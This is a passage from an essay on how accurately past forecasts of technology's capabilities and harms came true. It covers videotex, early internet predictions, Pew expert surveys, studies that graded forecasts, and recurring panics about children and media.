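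A study published by the Government of Canada (1983) took a third view, describing videotex and teletext as only two of thousands of uses for microchips and noting that they were spreading slowly compared with personal computers. It discussed access and privacy, which were also on the Institute's list, as well as diversity, vulnerability and employment. In the same period, The Christian Science Monitor's *An invasion of privacy; Home computers, cable TV* warned that a cable company's central computer could hold enough personal information to build a "psychographic" profile of a household, and that existing privacy law could not deal with this.

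These agreements are some of the best evidence that people can foresee a harm without knowing which technology will cause it. But they aren't fully independent, because writers on computers had been discussing privacy since the 1960s, and some may have repeated a familiar worry without working it out themselves.

Congress addressed part of the problem in a 1984 law that required cable companies to tell subscribers what personal information they collected and limited what they could disclose without consent. Lawmakers had understood the harm correctly, but the remedy applied only to services delivered by cable operators, so it did not protect people who later gave the same information to websites.

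### What the Institute got wrong

The Institute's researchers thought videotex might end the two-party system, as networks of voters supported "maybe hundreds" of slates of candidates. They imagined people voting from home and deciding routine questions by electronic referendum. They also expected consumers to order goods directly from factories, which would make each item on demand. Elderly relatives would become more welcome at home, they thought, because they could earn money at a terminal. Walton (1982) reported in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned* that the researchers expected families to decide what electronic schooling their children needed, and employers to want generalists more than specialists by 1998.

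Little of this happened, and the failure of videotex does not explain why. The web made it easier for voters to organise, but most American elections are still winner-take-all, so small parties rarely win. Online referenda would have needed new laws, and schooling at home would have needed parents with free time. Many of the Institute's failed forecasts required institutions to change. The harms on its list mostly required people to keep behaving as usual with a new tool. The privacy forecast, for example, only required companies to keep pursuing profit as they already did.

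The researchers missed some harms too. Neither the Times story nor Walton's account lists break-ins, junk mail, viruses or harassment among the researchers' concerns, although Metcalfe had already described break-ins and Postel had described junk mail. Someone who relied on the Institute's warnings would have prepared for privacy problems and neglected security.

It is also easy to overestimate the report's accuracy. Pew Research Center's look back at it quotes seven forecasts that sound familiar today and three that missed, but a writer impressed with the report selected them, so they can't be used to calculate a hit rate. The gap between the Institute's forecasts of harms and of capabilities is also smaller than it first seems. At the lowest level of specificity, the Institute was right about both the service and its harms. At the next level of specificity, it was wrong about the technical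 route but right about how several of the harms would work.

### Predictions from the first years of the web

The World Wide Web brought the public onto the internet in the 1990s. Book and Frontani report in *Forecasting the Internet* that the number of servers in the United States rose from 130 to 100,000 between 1993 and 1995. With their students at Elon University, they collected 244 predictions printed during those years in The New York Times and other large newspapers, in Wired, Newsweek and Time, and in Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They borrowed their method from Ithiel de Sola Pool's study of forecasts about the telephone.

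Book and Frontani found that many of the predictions concerned how information would change democracy, global relationships and the economy, and how people would package and sell it. They sorted the predictions by theme but did not check whether they came true, so the study has no hit rate. It does give a sense of what writers thought worth predicting. Only one of its 28 headings, on the lack of privacy, is plainly about a harm. A few others might be, such as the internet's potential to "connect and disconnect society". In the appendix, predictions about online shopping fill four pages, while those about privacy and spam fill one page each.

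The choice of sources may explain some of this. Wired hired experts to write about other experts and often about themselves, and it aimed to be for the internet what Rolling Stone was for music. A sample built around Wired will contain more enthusiasm than one drawn from, say, the records of computer security conferences.

Elon's researchers also built a larger database of more than 4,000 predictions from 1990 to 1995 by over 1,000 people. Elon University has published a selection that includes many more warnings:

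- **Viruses:** In 1995 Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems and later the head of Google, expected viruses to be "an extraordinarily serious problem over the next few years". Someone with a gun might attack one person, he said, but someone with a network could attack a million.
- **Fraud:** In 1993 the writer Howard Rheingold warned that people could hide their identities online and swindle others. Americans reported losing more than $4 billion to internet crime in 2020.
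- **Advertising:** In 1995 Justin Hall, an early online diarist, thought companies would use personal information to manipulate people, who would receive more personalised mail from products than from other people. Hall expected everyone to end up hating the internet.
- **Tracking:** In 1995 Roy Want, an inventor at Xerox, expected people to carry small devices that always knew where they were. The journalist who interviewed Want added that the devices might tell other people as well.

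Schmidt was right about viruses, even though he reasoned from the overly optimistic forecast that nearly all personal computers would be on networks within two or three years. Only about a quarter of Americans were online in 1998, but in May 2000 a program called ILOVEYOU reached millions of computers within days. Want's badges sent infrared signals to ceiling detectors, whereas the phones that later tracked people used satellites and radio masts, so the harm came through a different technology, as it had with videotex. Hall was right about the personal data and the targeting, but most people went on using the internet willingly.

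Views about attacks on the network were also related to people's politics. Elon University notes that those who played down the danger tended to oppose government regulation, such as a plan to give officials access to the keys for encrypted messages. Warnings of attacks supported the case for the plan, so its opponents had a reason to doubt them.

Janna Quitney Anderson, who organised the database, said in Pew Research Center's *Technology experts and scholars foresee a bigger role for the internet* that many early experts had shown striking "prescience". The database shows that people had thought of these harms by 1995, but it does not show whether a reader at the time could have told which warnings were right.

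### The survey of 2004

Anderson and Pew then surveyed experts about the internet's future. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports the answers of 1,286 people who responded online in the autumn of 2004, about half of whom had been online before 1993. The 24 questions included 14 predictions, and Pew had tried to balance good, bad and neutral outcomes. Respondents could agree with a prediction, disagree with it or challenge its wording. The survey is unusually useful because the same people judged harms and capabilities at the same time, mostly for the same deadline of 2014.

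Pew invited some experts and asked them to invite others, so the respondents were not a random sample. Fox and colleagues had also written the predictions to provoke a reaction, so a respondent who agreed with one was only judging someone else's forecast plausible.

| Prediction for 2014 | Kind | Agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A devastating attack on the information network or the power grid | Harm | 66% | Did not occur on a strict reading |
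| More surveillance through connected devices, and more arrests based on it | Harm | 59% | Surveillance grew; nobody can count the arrests |
| Most students in virtual classes for part of the school day | Benefit | 57% | False |
| Working and schooling at home sharply alter family life | Neutral | 56% | Unclear |
| An age of creativity, with free independent work that draws wide attention | Benefit | 54% | Largely true |
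| All media arrive by internet, and computers displace the television | Capability | 53% | Mostly false |
| 90% of Americans have much faster internet at home | Capability | 52% | False; about 70% of adults had broadband at home in 2013 |
| Most users can easily copy files through anonymous networks | Capability | 50% | Partly true |
| More zealots and firmer extremist groups | Harm | 48% | Plausible, but hard to count |
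| Much more civic involvement | Benefit | 42% | No clear rise |
| Substantial improvement in health care's main problems | Benefit | 39% | Mostly false |
| Larger social networks and more trust | Benefit | 39% | Larger networks, but no rise in trust |
| Most people filter out opposing views, which deepens polarisation | Harm | 32% | Polarisation grew; the cause is doubtful |
| Most American votes cast online | Capability | 32% | False |

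Respondents agreed most with the prediction of a devastating attack. By the end of 2014, no attack had shut down the American internet or blacked out a large part of the country. Hackers did cut power to about 230,000 people in December 2015, but in Ukraine. Some respondents had objected that "devastating" could mean almost anything. Simson Garfinkel, a writer on computer security, thought such attacks already happened once or twice a year unless the word implied deaths. The journalist Fred Hapgood doubted that any attack could take the whole internet down for 24 hours. Most of the experts who answered were wrong if "devastating" means deaths or a long national outage, but if it means only very expensive, such attacks had already happened before the survey began.

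The surveillance prediction was more accurate. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the US government was collecting telephone and internet records in bulk. Police were also routinely using location data from suspects' phones. But one respondent pointed out in 2004 that arrests would rise anyway as the population grew, and that secrecy would make the government's spying impossible to measure. The law professor Susan Crawford correctly expected private companies to do most of the watching, in order to sell things. She also expected them to keep their databases from the authorities, but the authorities often obtained the data.

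The prediction about political filtering combined three claims: that most people would filter out opposing views, that this would polarise politics further, and that consensus would become difficult or impossible. People sometimes cite the low agreement with it as evidence that experts failed to foresee polarisation, but an expert could expect polarisation and still reject one of the other claims. American politics did become more polarised. But Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation had grown most among older Americans, who used the internet least, and other researchers found that most people still came across opposing views online. Respondents such as Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University, who expected polarisation to continue for other reasons with some help from the internet, may have been closer to the truth than those who agreed with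 the prediction.

Respondents were equally doubtful about online voting, and they were right. Many argued that no network could ever be completely secure. One added that voting from home would remove the protection of a secret ballot, because somebody could stand over the voter. American election officials still relied on polling places and postal ballots, and offered online voting mainly to some citizens overseas.

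More than half of the respondents agreed with seven of the predictions, but only two of those, on surveillance and creativity, largely came true. Predictions of harm did slightly better than the other kinds, since one of the four was mostly right and two others were partly right or plausible. But there were only four, and they were also harder to prove wrong. The three predictions easiest to check, which gave a share of students, households or votes, were all optimistic, and none came true.

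### What surprised the experts

Fox and colleagues also asked respondents, who knew the internet better than almost anyone, what had surprised them over the previous decade. Many had misjudged which uses of the internet would succeed. One said that email was expected but the web "took us completely by surprise". Another recalled being unsure in 1992 whether the web would beat rival systems such as Gopher. Several had expected online learning and voting to arrive sooner.

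They had misjudged harms in a different way, by underestimating their severity. Peter Levine of the University of Maryland said spam and viruses were worse than he would have predicted, and another respondent had not expected pornography to have so large an effect. Neither suggested that the problem itself was new to them.

None of the survey's 14 predictions dealt with online harassment, teenagers' mental health, compulsive use or the power of a few large platforms, although Facebook had opened seven months earlier. James Brancheau, a media analyst, did foresee "digital media titans" that would take over advertising revenue, and named Google and Starbucks as candidates.

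### The look back from 2020

Pew and Elon University repeated the exercise many times, and four of the later rounds, between 2005 and 2011, asked about life in 2020. In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of those predictions and interviewed some of the people who had commented on them. They often chose people whose views had held up well, so the interviews are better evidence of what good forecasters missed than of how well forecasters did in general.

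Forecasts of capability had mixed results. In 2005–06, 56% of survey respondents expected a worldwide network to offer very cheap mobile connections to anyone, anywhere, by 2020. Mobile networks reached most of the world, but nearly half of the world's people still did not use mobile internet. Virtual reality spread more slowly than some had expected. David Clark, one of the internet's early engineers, correctly doubted that English would displace other languages online, arguing that it was easier for a thousand entrepreneurs to translate a web page into Chinese than for a billion Chinese people to learn English.

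The most confident forecast about social effects was also among the hardest to grade. In 2009–10, 81% of respondents agreed that the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020. The question drew on a dispute between the writer Nicholas Carr, who thought constant searching and skimming weakened concentration, and the futurist Jamais Cascio, who thought it strengthened the ability to solve new problems. Vogels and colleagues found some research supporting each view and noted that people disagree about what intelligence is.

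Cascio said in 2020 that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He and other futurists had treated it as a tool for finding information, but much of what people did online was interact with one another. Because they misjudged how people would use the internet, they failed to foresee a whole class of harm. Someone who pictured it as a library would worry about attention and accuracy, but probably not about bullying or envy.

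Other forecasters predicted the right kind of harm but underestimated its severity. In 2007–08, 56% of respondents disagreed that the internet would help to make people much more tolerant by 2020. One of them, the digital strategist Christine Boese, expected more polarisation and extremism but did not foresee that people would come to live in "bifurcated realities" offline as well. Carr, who had been among the most pessimistic forecasters, was stunned by how quickly smartphones and social media changed people's behaviour.

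### The internet forecasts compared

The warnings about security, junk mail and privacy were all based on what was already true of the network, just as Ware's warnings had been based on what was already true of shared computers. Forecasters had more trouble predicting harms that depended on what people would choose to do online, such as spending hours on social media.

The table uses the same scale as before. Where a forecast gives a date but skips a lower level, the table says so.

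| Year and author | Capability or harm | How specific | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973, Metcalfe | Harm: growing numbers of break-ins through weak passwords and open telephone lines | 2 | True, and already under way |
| 1975, Postel | Harm: unwanted messages could overwhelm the computers that receive them | 2 | True; advertisers caused much of it, not faulty machines |
| 1982, Institute for the Future | Capability: two-way videotex in 40% of households by 2000 | 4 | Wrong technology; about 42% had the internet |
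| 1982, Institute for the Future | Harm: data about households will flow out of the home | 2 | True |
| 1982, Institute for the Future | Harm: political or economic manipulation of users | 2 | Attempts common; effect disputed |
| 1982, Institute for the Future | Neither (a political effect): the end of the two-party system | 2 | False |
| 1982, Weinstein | Harm: the cost of online services will divide society | 2 | True, though the gap narrowed |
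| 1989, Bellovin | Harm: attackers can impersonate trusted computers | 2 | True by 1994; largely neglected until then |
| 1993, Rheingold | Harm: swindlers will exploit hidden identities | 2 | True |
| 1995, Schmidt | Harm: viruses will become extremely serious within a few years | 4 | True by 2000 |
| 1995, Hall | Harm: advertisers will use personal data to manipulate people, who will hate the internet | 2 | Right about the data, wrong about the hatred |
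| 2004, survey (66% agreed) | Harm: a devastating attack on the network or power grid within ten years | 1, plus a date and an undefined severity | False on a strict reading |
| 2004, survey (59% agreed) | Harm: more surveillance through connected devices, and more arrests, by 2014 | 2, plus a date | True about surveillance; arrests not gradable |
| 2004, survey (32% agreed) | Harm: most people will filter out opposing views by 2014, which will deepen polarisation | 4 | Polarisation grew; mechanism doubtful |
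| 2004, survey (52% agreed) | Capability: much faster internet in 90% of American homes by 2014 | 4 | False |
| 2004, survey (32% agreed) | Capability: most American votes cast online by 2014 | 4 | False |
| 2005–06, survey (56% agreed) | Capability: very cheap mobile connections for anyone, anywhere, by 2020 | 4 | Partly true |
| 2009–10, survey (81% agreed) | Neither (a social benefit): greater human intelligence by 2020 | 2, plus a date | Too vague to grade |

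## Studies that graded old technology forecasts, 1976–2018

### Can anyone grade a social prediction?

Since the 1970s a few researchers have collected old forecasts in bulk and graded each one. The social scientist Fred Iklé had already asked in *Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?* (1967) whether anyone could do this for predictions about society.

Iklé thought that the most important predictions guide decisions, and that this makes them hard to grade. Someone who buys shares in Chrysler instead of Ford can compare the two prices later, but someone who buys a Chrysler car never finds out how the Ford would have run. Warnings about technology are usually like the choice of car, because a government that acts on a warning never finds out what would have happened if it hadn't. Iklé proposed that one set of predictions is better than another if people who follow it end up with a future they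 like more, though he admitted that they can rarely tell, even in hindsight.

Iklé also divided a social prediction into two parts: what will happen and how people will feel about it. A meteorologist can't say long in advance how hot Paris will be on particular days in July, but knows which temperatures make visitors uncomfortable. A perfume chemist can predict a new compound's boiling point but not whether anyone will like the smell. A committee on the social effects of technology has to predict both, and Iklé expected it to do badly at both. Harm forecasts have the same difficulty, because an outcome is a harm only if it matters to people. Iklé pointed out that a few decades earlier most people had thought it bad for a population to stop growing, but by 1967 many were in favour of it.

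Forecasters also tend to choose topics that have troubled them recently. Iklé noticed that the commission behind the *Daedalus* forecasts for 2000 had almost the same agenda as President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programme, announced the year before. Choosing topics this way may produce a good hit rate, because many current problems persist, but poor coverage, since forecasters miss the new problems they aren't looking for.

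Even so, Iklé thought some social predictions were impressive. In a poll around New York in April 1937, 62% of respondents expected another great European war to start between 1939 and 1945, and 73% expected the United States not to stay neutral. He was less impressed by a panel of experts RAND consulted in 1963 and 1964. They gave such high probabilities of nuclear war that he doubted they took their own estimates seriously. If they had, he thought, they would have rearranged their lives or campaigned for stronger defences.

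### Effects and technical changes

The first large grading study is also the most direct evidence against the idea that harms are easier to foresee than capabilities. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) describes the sample as 1,556 published predictions about social, technological, economic and political change. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of technical changes.

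Accuracy also varied widely by subject. *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, a textbook, gives Wise's results for 18 areas. In the median area, 45% of forecasts were right, and half of the areas fell between 38% and 51%. Accuracy was lowest for housing, at 18% (about four of 22 forecasts), and highest for new materials, at 78% (about 14 of 18). Both extremes are based on very few forecasts.

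Wise's abstract reported that the difference between effects and technical changes was significant but did not give its size. With 1,556 predictions, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If half of them concerned effects and about 45% of all predictions came true, a gap of five percentage points would be enough. Wise's finding therefore shows that effects were harder to forecast, but possibly only slightly.

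Wise's category of effects includes benefits as well as harms. If, for example, 35% of effect forecasts came true and one in five was a warning, the same total could result from 60% of warnings and 29% of promised benefits coming true, or from only 15% of warnings and 40% of benefits.

Most forecasts of technology's effects in Wise's period may well have predicted benefits. In Ogburn and Gilfillan's 1933 list of radio's effects, at most 17% of the entries described a loss or a problem. If Wise's sample was similar, the result mostly reflects how often people were wrong about benefits. It would still count against a broad claim that social consequences are easy to foresee, but it would not show whether forecasts of harms were more or less accurate than forecasts of benefits.

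The historian Jill Lepore reached a similar view after reading forecasts from 1968 about life in 2018. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes her conclusion that most of the expected machines had arrived but that most had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated". She gave her impression without counting successes and failures, so it adds only a little to Wise's evidence.

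### Who made the better forecasts

In these studies, experts were little or no better than other people at forecasting technology. Wise concluded that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Armstrong, however, describes the same study as showing a small advantage for people with experience in the relevant field. He argued from this and other research that expertise beyond a low minimum does little to help people forecast change, although it does help them assess the current situation. Book and Frontani mention a later study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed.

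In a 1983 study, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool examined forecasts about the telephone from 1876 to the Second World War to find out who had foreseen its social effects and by what methods. According to Book and Frontani, Pool found that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together, which few people did.

Alexander Graham Bell was one of the exceptions. In 1878, when most telephones joined only two fixed points, he described to investors a network of wires that would connect homes, shops and factories through a central office. Bell had to think about who would pay for it, as well as whether it would work. By contrast, the people who expected radio to print newspapers in the home misjudged the market, although they were right that the machine would work.

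Pool found that side effects were one of the five main subjects of the telephone forecasts. The others were when the telephone would be available, what people would use it for, how it would interact with other technologies and whether it would help to meet social goals. Some writers, mostly journalists and reformers rather than telephone developers or experts on policing, wrongly expected the telephone to defeat crime. It helped people to call the police, but it also helped bookmakers to take illegal bets.

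This example is an overoptimistic forecast of a benefit, so it can't show whether people were good at foreseeing the telephone's harms. Pool also studied a technology that succeeded, so his study would miss anyone who combined technical and market analysis just as carefully for a product that failed. His explanation of good forecasting therefore needs testing on failed technologies as well.

Pool also noticed that visionary forecasts stopped once a large share of American homes had a telephone. Harms that appear only with mass use may therefore arrive after most people have stopped speculating about the technology. Early forecasts would then cover a smaller share of the harms, even if they were accurate.

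A similar combination of technical and social reasoning produced a well-known warning about nuclear weapons. In 1909 the chemist Frederick Soddy published a popular book suggesting that somebody would one day unlock the energy in uranium. As Iklé recounts, the novelist H. G. Wells combined this idea with the assumption that countries would keep fighting wars, and in 1914 he described a war of the 1950s in which they used "atomic bombs". Wells was right about the kind of weapon but set its use about a decade too late. His warning depended on a forecast of the capability, so it is not an example of someone foreseeing a harm while the capability remained obscure.

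### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published forecasts that were much easier to grade. *A Framework for Speculation* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967) listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, and the list also appeared in their book *The Year 2000*. Because the list was complete and every item had the same deadline, a later grader did not have to choose which forecasts to include.

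Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science, industry and universities to grade the whole list. Each judge gave each forecast a 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for wrong, or 5 if the judge wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast passed if its average score was 2 or lower.

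About 45% passed, according to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. The four best and four worst forecasts were:

- **Best:** cheap, high-capacity communication for homes and businesses; pervasive business use of computers; satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers; and many uses for lasers.
- **Worst:** human hibernation for months or years; human hibernation for hours or days; nuclear explosives for mining and power generation; and a cheap, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

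Under the averaging rule, a forecast could fail even though most judges thought it had come true. This would happen if five judges gave it 2 and three gave it 3, for an average of 2.4. A forecast could also pass even though half the judges thought it had not happened yet, for example if four gave it 1 and four gave it 3. The judges disagreed most about vague entries, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

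Even the forecasts with numbers were open to dispute. Kahn and Wiener expected tiny battery-operated televisions for less than $20. Since $20 in 1967 was worth about $100 in 2000, the grade depends on whether a judge adjusts the price for inflation.

Albright sorted the hundred forecasts into nine fields. The most important result was that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field scored above 50%. He attributed the difference to steady improvements in capability and cost that forecasters could already see in 1967. A forecaster who knew that computing would keep getting cheaper could ask what people would do with it once they could afford it.

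When engineers have a steady trend to extend, as Gordon Moore did with chips, people can forecast many of the resulting capabilities decades ahead. The premise that nobody can forecast capabilities is therefore too strong. But hibernation had no comparable trend, so forecasters could not have extended a line on a graph to judge how close laboratories were to achieving it.

Still, the 80% score overstates how predictable computing was. Businesses were already buying computers in large numbers in 1967, so forecasting "pervasive" use took little foresight. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely the same hundred innovations were, so we can't tell how surprising the correct forecasts would have seemed.

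Kahn and Wiener also listed different routes to similar capabilities. They forecast that homes and businesses would share large computers and pay by the meter, but also that households would have their own computers. At least one of these was likely to succeed, but the list would have been little help to a planner who needed to know which. Grading a list measures only the share of its forecasts that came true, and Albright's judges were not asked which important innovations Kahn and Wiener had missed.

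Kahn and Wiener do not seem to have known how unreliable most of their forecasts were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with that argument in 90 to 95% of cases. Muehlhauser thinks this means they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to come true. Their wording allows a weaker reading, but they also listed 25 separate "less likely" innovations with probabilities of up to about 83%. This suggests they gave the main hundred higher probabilities, so they were badly overconfident on either reading.

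A few entries describe capabilities with an obvious harmful use, such as new and possibly very simple methods of lethal biological and chemical warfare. But Kahn and Wiener forecast that the methods would exist, not that anyone would kill people with them. Grading the list therefore tests capability forecasts and almost no harm forecasts.

### Whether something will happen and when

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) examined how often forecasts were right about what would happen but wrong about the date, and whether some methods avoided this error. They used about 300 technology forecasts that they had analysed for the US Defense Department. Of the nine attributes they tested, only the forecasting method and the length of time ahead made a statistically significant difference to accuracy.

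Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur and quantitative methods at predicting when. Expert forecasts had the highest share of events that eventually happened, on time or not, while forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about timing.

Accuracy fell sharply for more distant dates. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) that in Fye's study, 38 to 39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. Fye and colleagues found no general tendency for forecasts to be too early or too late. They also found, as Albright had, that forecasts about computers and robots succeeded more often than others, although their data did not explain why.

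Experts who were right about an event but ten years wrong about its date would count as failures in most studies that grade forecasts. Such studies can undervalue a useful warning, because many precautions don't depend on a date.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extended this work to subjects other than technology. Open Philanthropy, which funds research, selected 17 documents containing forecasts for at least ten years ahead. Mullins excluded one because it only repeated other people's forecasts. The other 16 contained 761 forecasts clear enough to check, and her team could establish the outcomes of 435.

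Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecast gave a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range. By this rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. Her breakdown by subject accounts for 147 of them:

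| Subject | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 135 | 56 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 25 | 10 | 40% |
| Technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| Energy | 32 | 10 | 31% |
| Environment | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |

The length of the forecast made almost no difference to the success rate, which was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20 years. This is compatible with the findings of Fye and colleagues, who had compared long forecasts with short ones. Mullins's rule also allowed more error for longer forecasts, so a prediction made in 1967 for 2000 counted as a success if it came true at any time from about 1990 to 2010.

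Her results for technology are harder to reconcile with Fye's, since 37% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded in her sample, compared with 14% in Fye's. Selection may explain some of the difference, because Open Philanthropy chose documents partly for their analytical rigour.

Mullins agreed with Fye and colleagues that trend analysis did better than expert opinion. In her sample, 48% of forecasts based on quantitative trends succeeded, compared with 16% of those from experts. But nearly all of the expert forecasts came from the 1964 RAND study whose estimates of nuclear war Iklé had doubted. Their low success rate may therefore reflect that panel more than experts in general.

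Some of the panel's forecasts were also very hard to interpret. The panel predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the US Army had introduced the bazooka in 1942. Mullins's researchers suspected that they had misunderstood what the panel meant. Of all the forecasts they checked, 41% needed at least moderate interpretation.

### How strict the grader is

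Success rates can depend as much on the grading rule as on the quality of the forecasts. Albright's judges counted innovations they judged to be good predictions, while Mullins wanted a dated event and normally two sources for it. Mullins also graded some forecasts from *The Year 2000*, and 12 of 32 (38%) succeeded, compared with Albright's 45%. The two samples were not identical, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of the rule.

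More lenient grading can produce a much higher score. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, Paul Crabtree judged in 2007 that about 80% of the forecasts in H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right. Wells may have been an unusually good forecaster, but his score can't be compared with the 35% in Mullins's study because Crabtree gave partial credit. Grading harms by Crabtree's rule and capabilities by Mullins's would make harms look far more predictable, even if both sets of forecasts were equally good.

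### The study that nobody has done

No study appears to grade warnings about technology separately from promises and compare both with capability forecasts. The 24 environmental forecasts in Mullins's sample come closest to a set of harm forecasts, and only seven of them succeeded. With so few cases, the underlying success rate could plausibly be between about 15% and 49%, a range that includes the rate she found for technology forecasts. Many environmental forecasts also predict the size of a change, and a forecaster can get the size wrong while being right that the change will do damage.

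Professional forecasters have little reason to do the missing study themselves. Hines (2009), in *How accurate are your forecasts*, explains that many forecasts are secret and belong to the clients who paid for them. Clients also decide whether to act on a forecast soon after receiving it, so few people want to pay to check it decades later.

The methods for such a study have existed for a long time. *Evaluation designs for technology assessments and forecasts* (1977) set out designs for evaluating one study or comparing several, either planned in advance or carried out afterwards. A comparison of old harm and capability forecasts could work as follows:

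1. **Choose complete documents that contain both kinds of forecast.** The 1937 federal study of technology and the 1982 videotex report would be suitable. Researchers would extract every forecast, including the dull ones.
2. **Classify the forecasts before checking them.** One group would label each forecast as a capability, a benefit or a harm, and record its mechanism, severity and date. Its members should not know which documents later became famous for being right.
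3. **Grade the outcomes separately.** At least two other people would check each forecast, using the same rule for harms and capabilities. They would record whether the event happened at all as well as whether it happened on time.
4. **Look for prevention.** If a harm did not occur, researchers would check whether anyone had acted against it, and compare places that acted with places that did not.
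5. **List the harms that did occur.** People who had not read the forecasts would compile this list from court cases, accident records and medical research. Without it, the study could measure hit rate but not coverage.

Iklé's point about changing values would complicate the second and fifth steps. Researchers could reduce the problem by judging whether each outcome was a harm by the standards of the forecaster's time and by those of their own. If the two judgments differed, they could report the forecast separately.

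The study would also need to be large. If 45% of capability forecasts and 35% of harm forecasts came true, researchers would need about 375 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only 12% of the entries in Ogburn and Gilfillan's list clearly named a harm. At that rate, researchers would have to collect more than 3,000 forecasts of effects to find 375 harm forecasts. That is about twice the number of predictions of all kinds that Wise graded. Detecting a larger difference, such as 60% against 40%, would take only about 100 forecasts of each kind.

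## Fears that recur with each new medium, and how many were false alarms

Nobody has graded the accuracy of warnings about technology separately from that of promises, but several researchers have studied which warnings people make. Their work supports the main objection to the claim that harms are easier to foresee than capabilities. Critics raise much the same fears about every new technology: that it will corrupt children, spread crime, weaken morals, destroy jobs, expose people's private lives and create a monopoly. If critics always raise all six fears, some will usually come true, even if the critics know nothing about the technology.

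Suppose critics raise these six fears about each of four technologies, and six of the 24 forecasts come true. The hit rate is only 25%, but if no other harms occur, coverage is 100%. Someone who copied the same list each time would get the same score. A harm forecast shows foresight only if it improves on that list by leaving out fears that won't come true, adding harms that aren't on it, or explaining how a harm will come about.

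### The same questions about film, radio and television

Wartella and Reeves (1985), in *Historical Trends in Research on Children and the Media*, reviewed American research from 1900 to 1960. They found that public worry prompted the research and that academics asked similar questions about each medium. As each new medium grew, researchers moved on to it. They usually began by measuring who used the medium and for how long, then studied physical and emotional harm, and then changes in children's knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

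Wartella and Jennings (2000), in *Children and Computers*, found the same pattern in early research on home computers. Hopes recurred along with the fears:

| Medium | What supporters promised | What critics feared |
|---|---|---|
| Film, from the 1900s | Education and "a great new social force" | Crime, delinquency and sexual misconduct |
| Radio, from the 1920s | Information for every home, and an end to isolation | Less reading and churchgoing, nightmares, juvenile crime |
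| Television, from the 1940s | "The biggest classroom the world has ever seen" | Violence, poor taste, withdrawn and addictive behaviour |
| Computers, from the 1980s | Learning and contact with other people | Addiction, sexual images, loss of privacy |

Researchers also kept giving similar answers. In 1933 the Payne Fund studies, twelve volumes on films and young people, mostly concluded that a film's effect depended on the child's age, sex, experience and surroundings. Researchers said much the same about radio in the 1940s. Wartella (2018), in *A Brief History of Children and Media Research*, quotes the best-known conclusion of a 1972 study for the US Surgeon General: "For some children under some circumstances some television has an effect". That is almost certainly true, but it gives parents and regulators little guidance.

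### Why the cycle restarts

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why researchers keep returning to the same questions. Orben, a psychologist, named the cycle after Sisyphus, who in Greek myth had to push a boulder up a hill for ever because it always rolled back down. It has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology spreads, and people assume that it affects all its users in the same way. They link it to a problem that already worries them, such as teenage crime.
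2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by standing up to the technology's makers, and ask scientists to find a solution. This can be easier than dealing with poverty or bad schools.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists have no shared theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again. They first ask whether the new one harms children in general. Only later do they ask which children and which content, or whether troubled children simply use it more.
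4. **No progress and a new panic.** The research takes too long to guide policy. Another technology becomes popular, and public concern moves to it.

Comic books went through the early stages in the 1950s. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham said they contributed to many children's problems. Legislators restricted comics and publishers adopted a strict code, but teenage aggression remained a problem. In 2012 Carol Tilley, who had examined Wertham's papers, reported that he had altered some of his evidence.

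Orben's main example is radio. The number of radios Americans owned rose from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. In 1936, children in New York homes with a radio listened for one to three hours a day. Cantril and Allport had worried about radio's power over whole populations, but the paediatrician Mary Preston worried about children's health. In 1941 she reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". She found that children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health.

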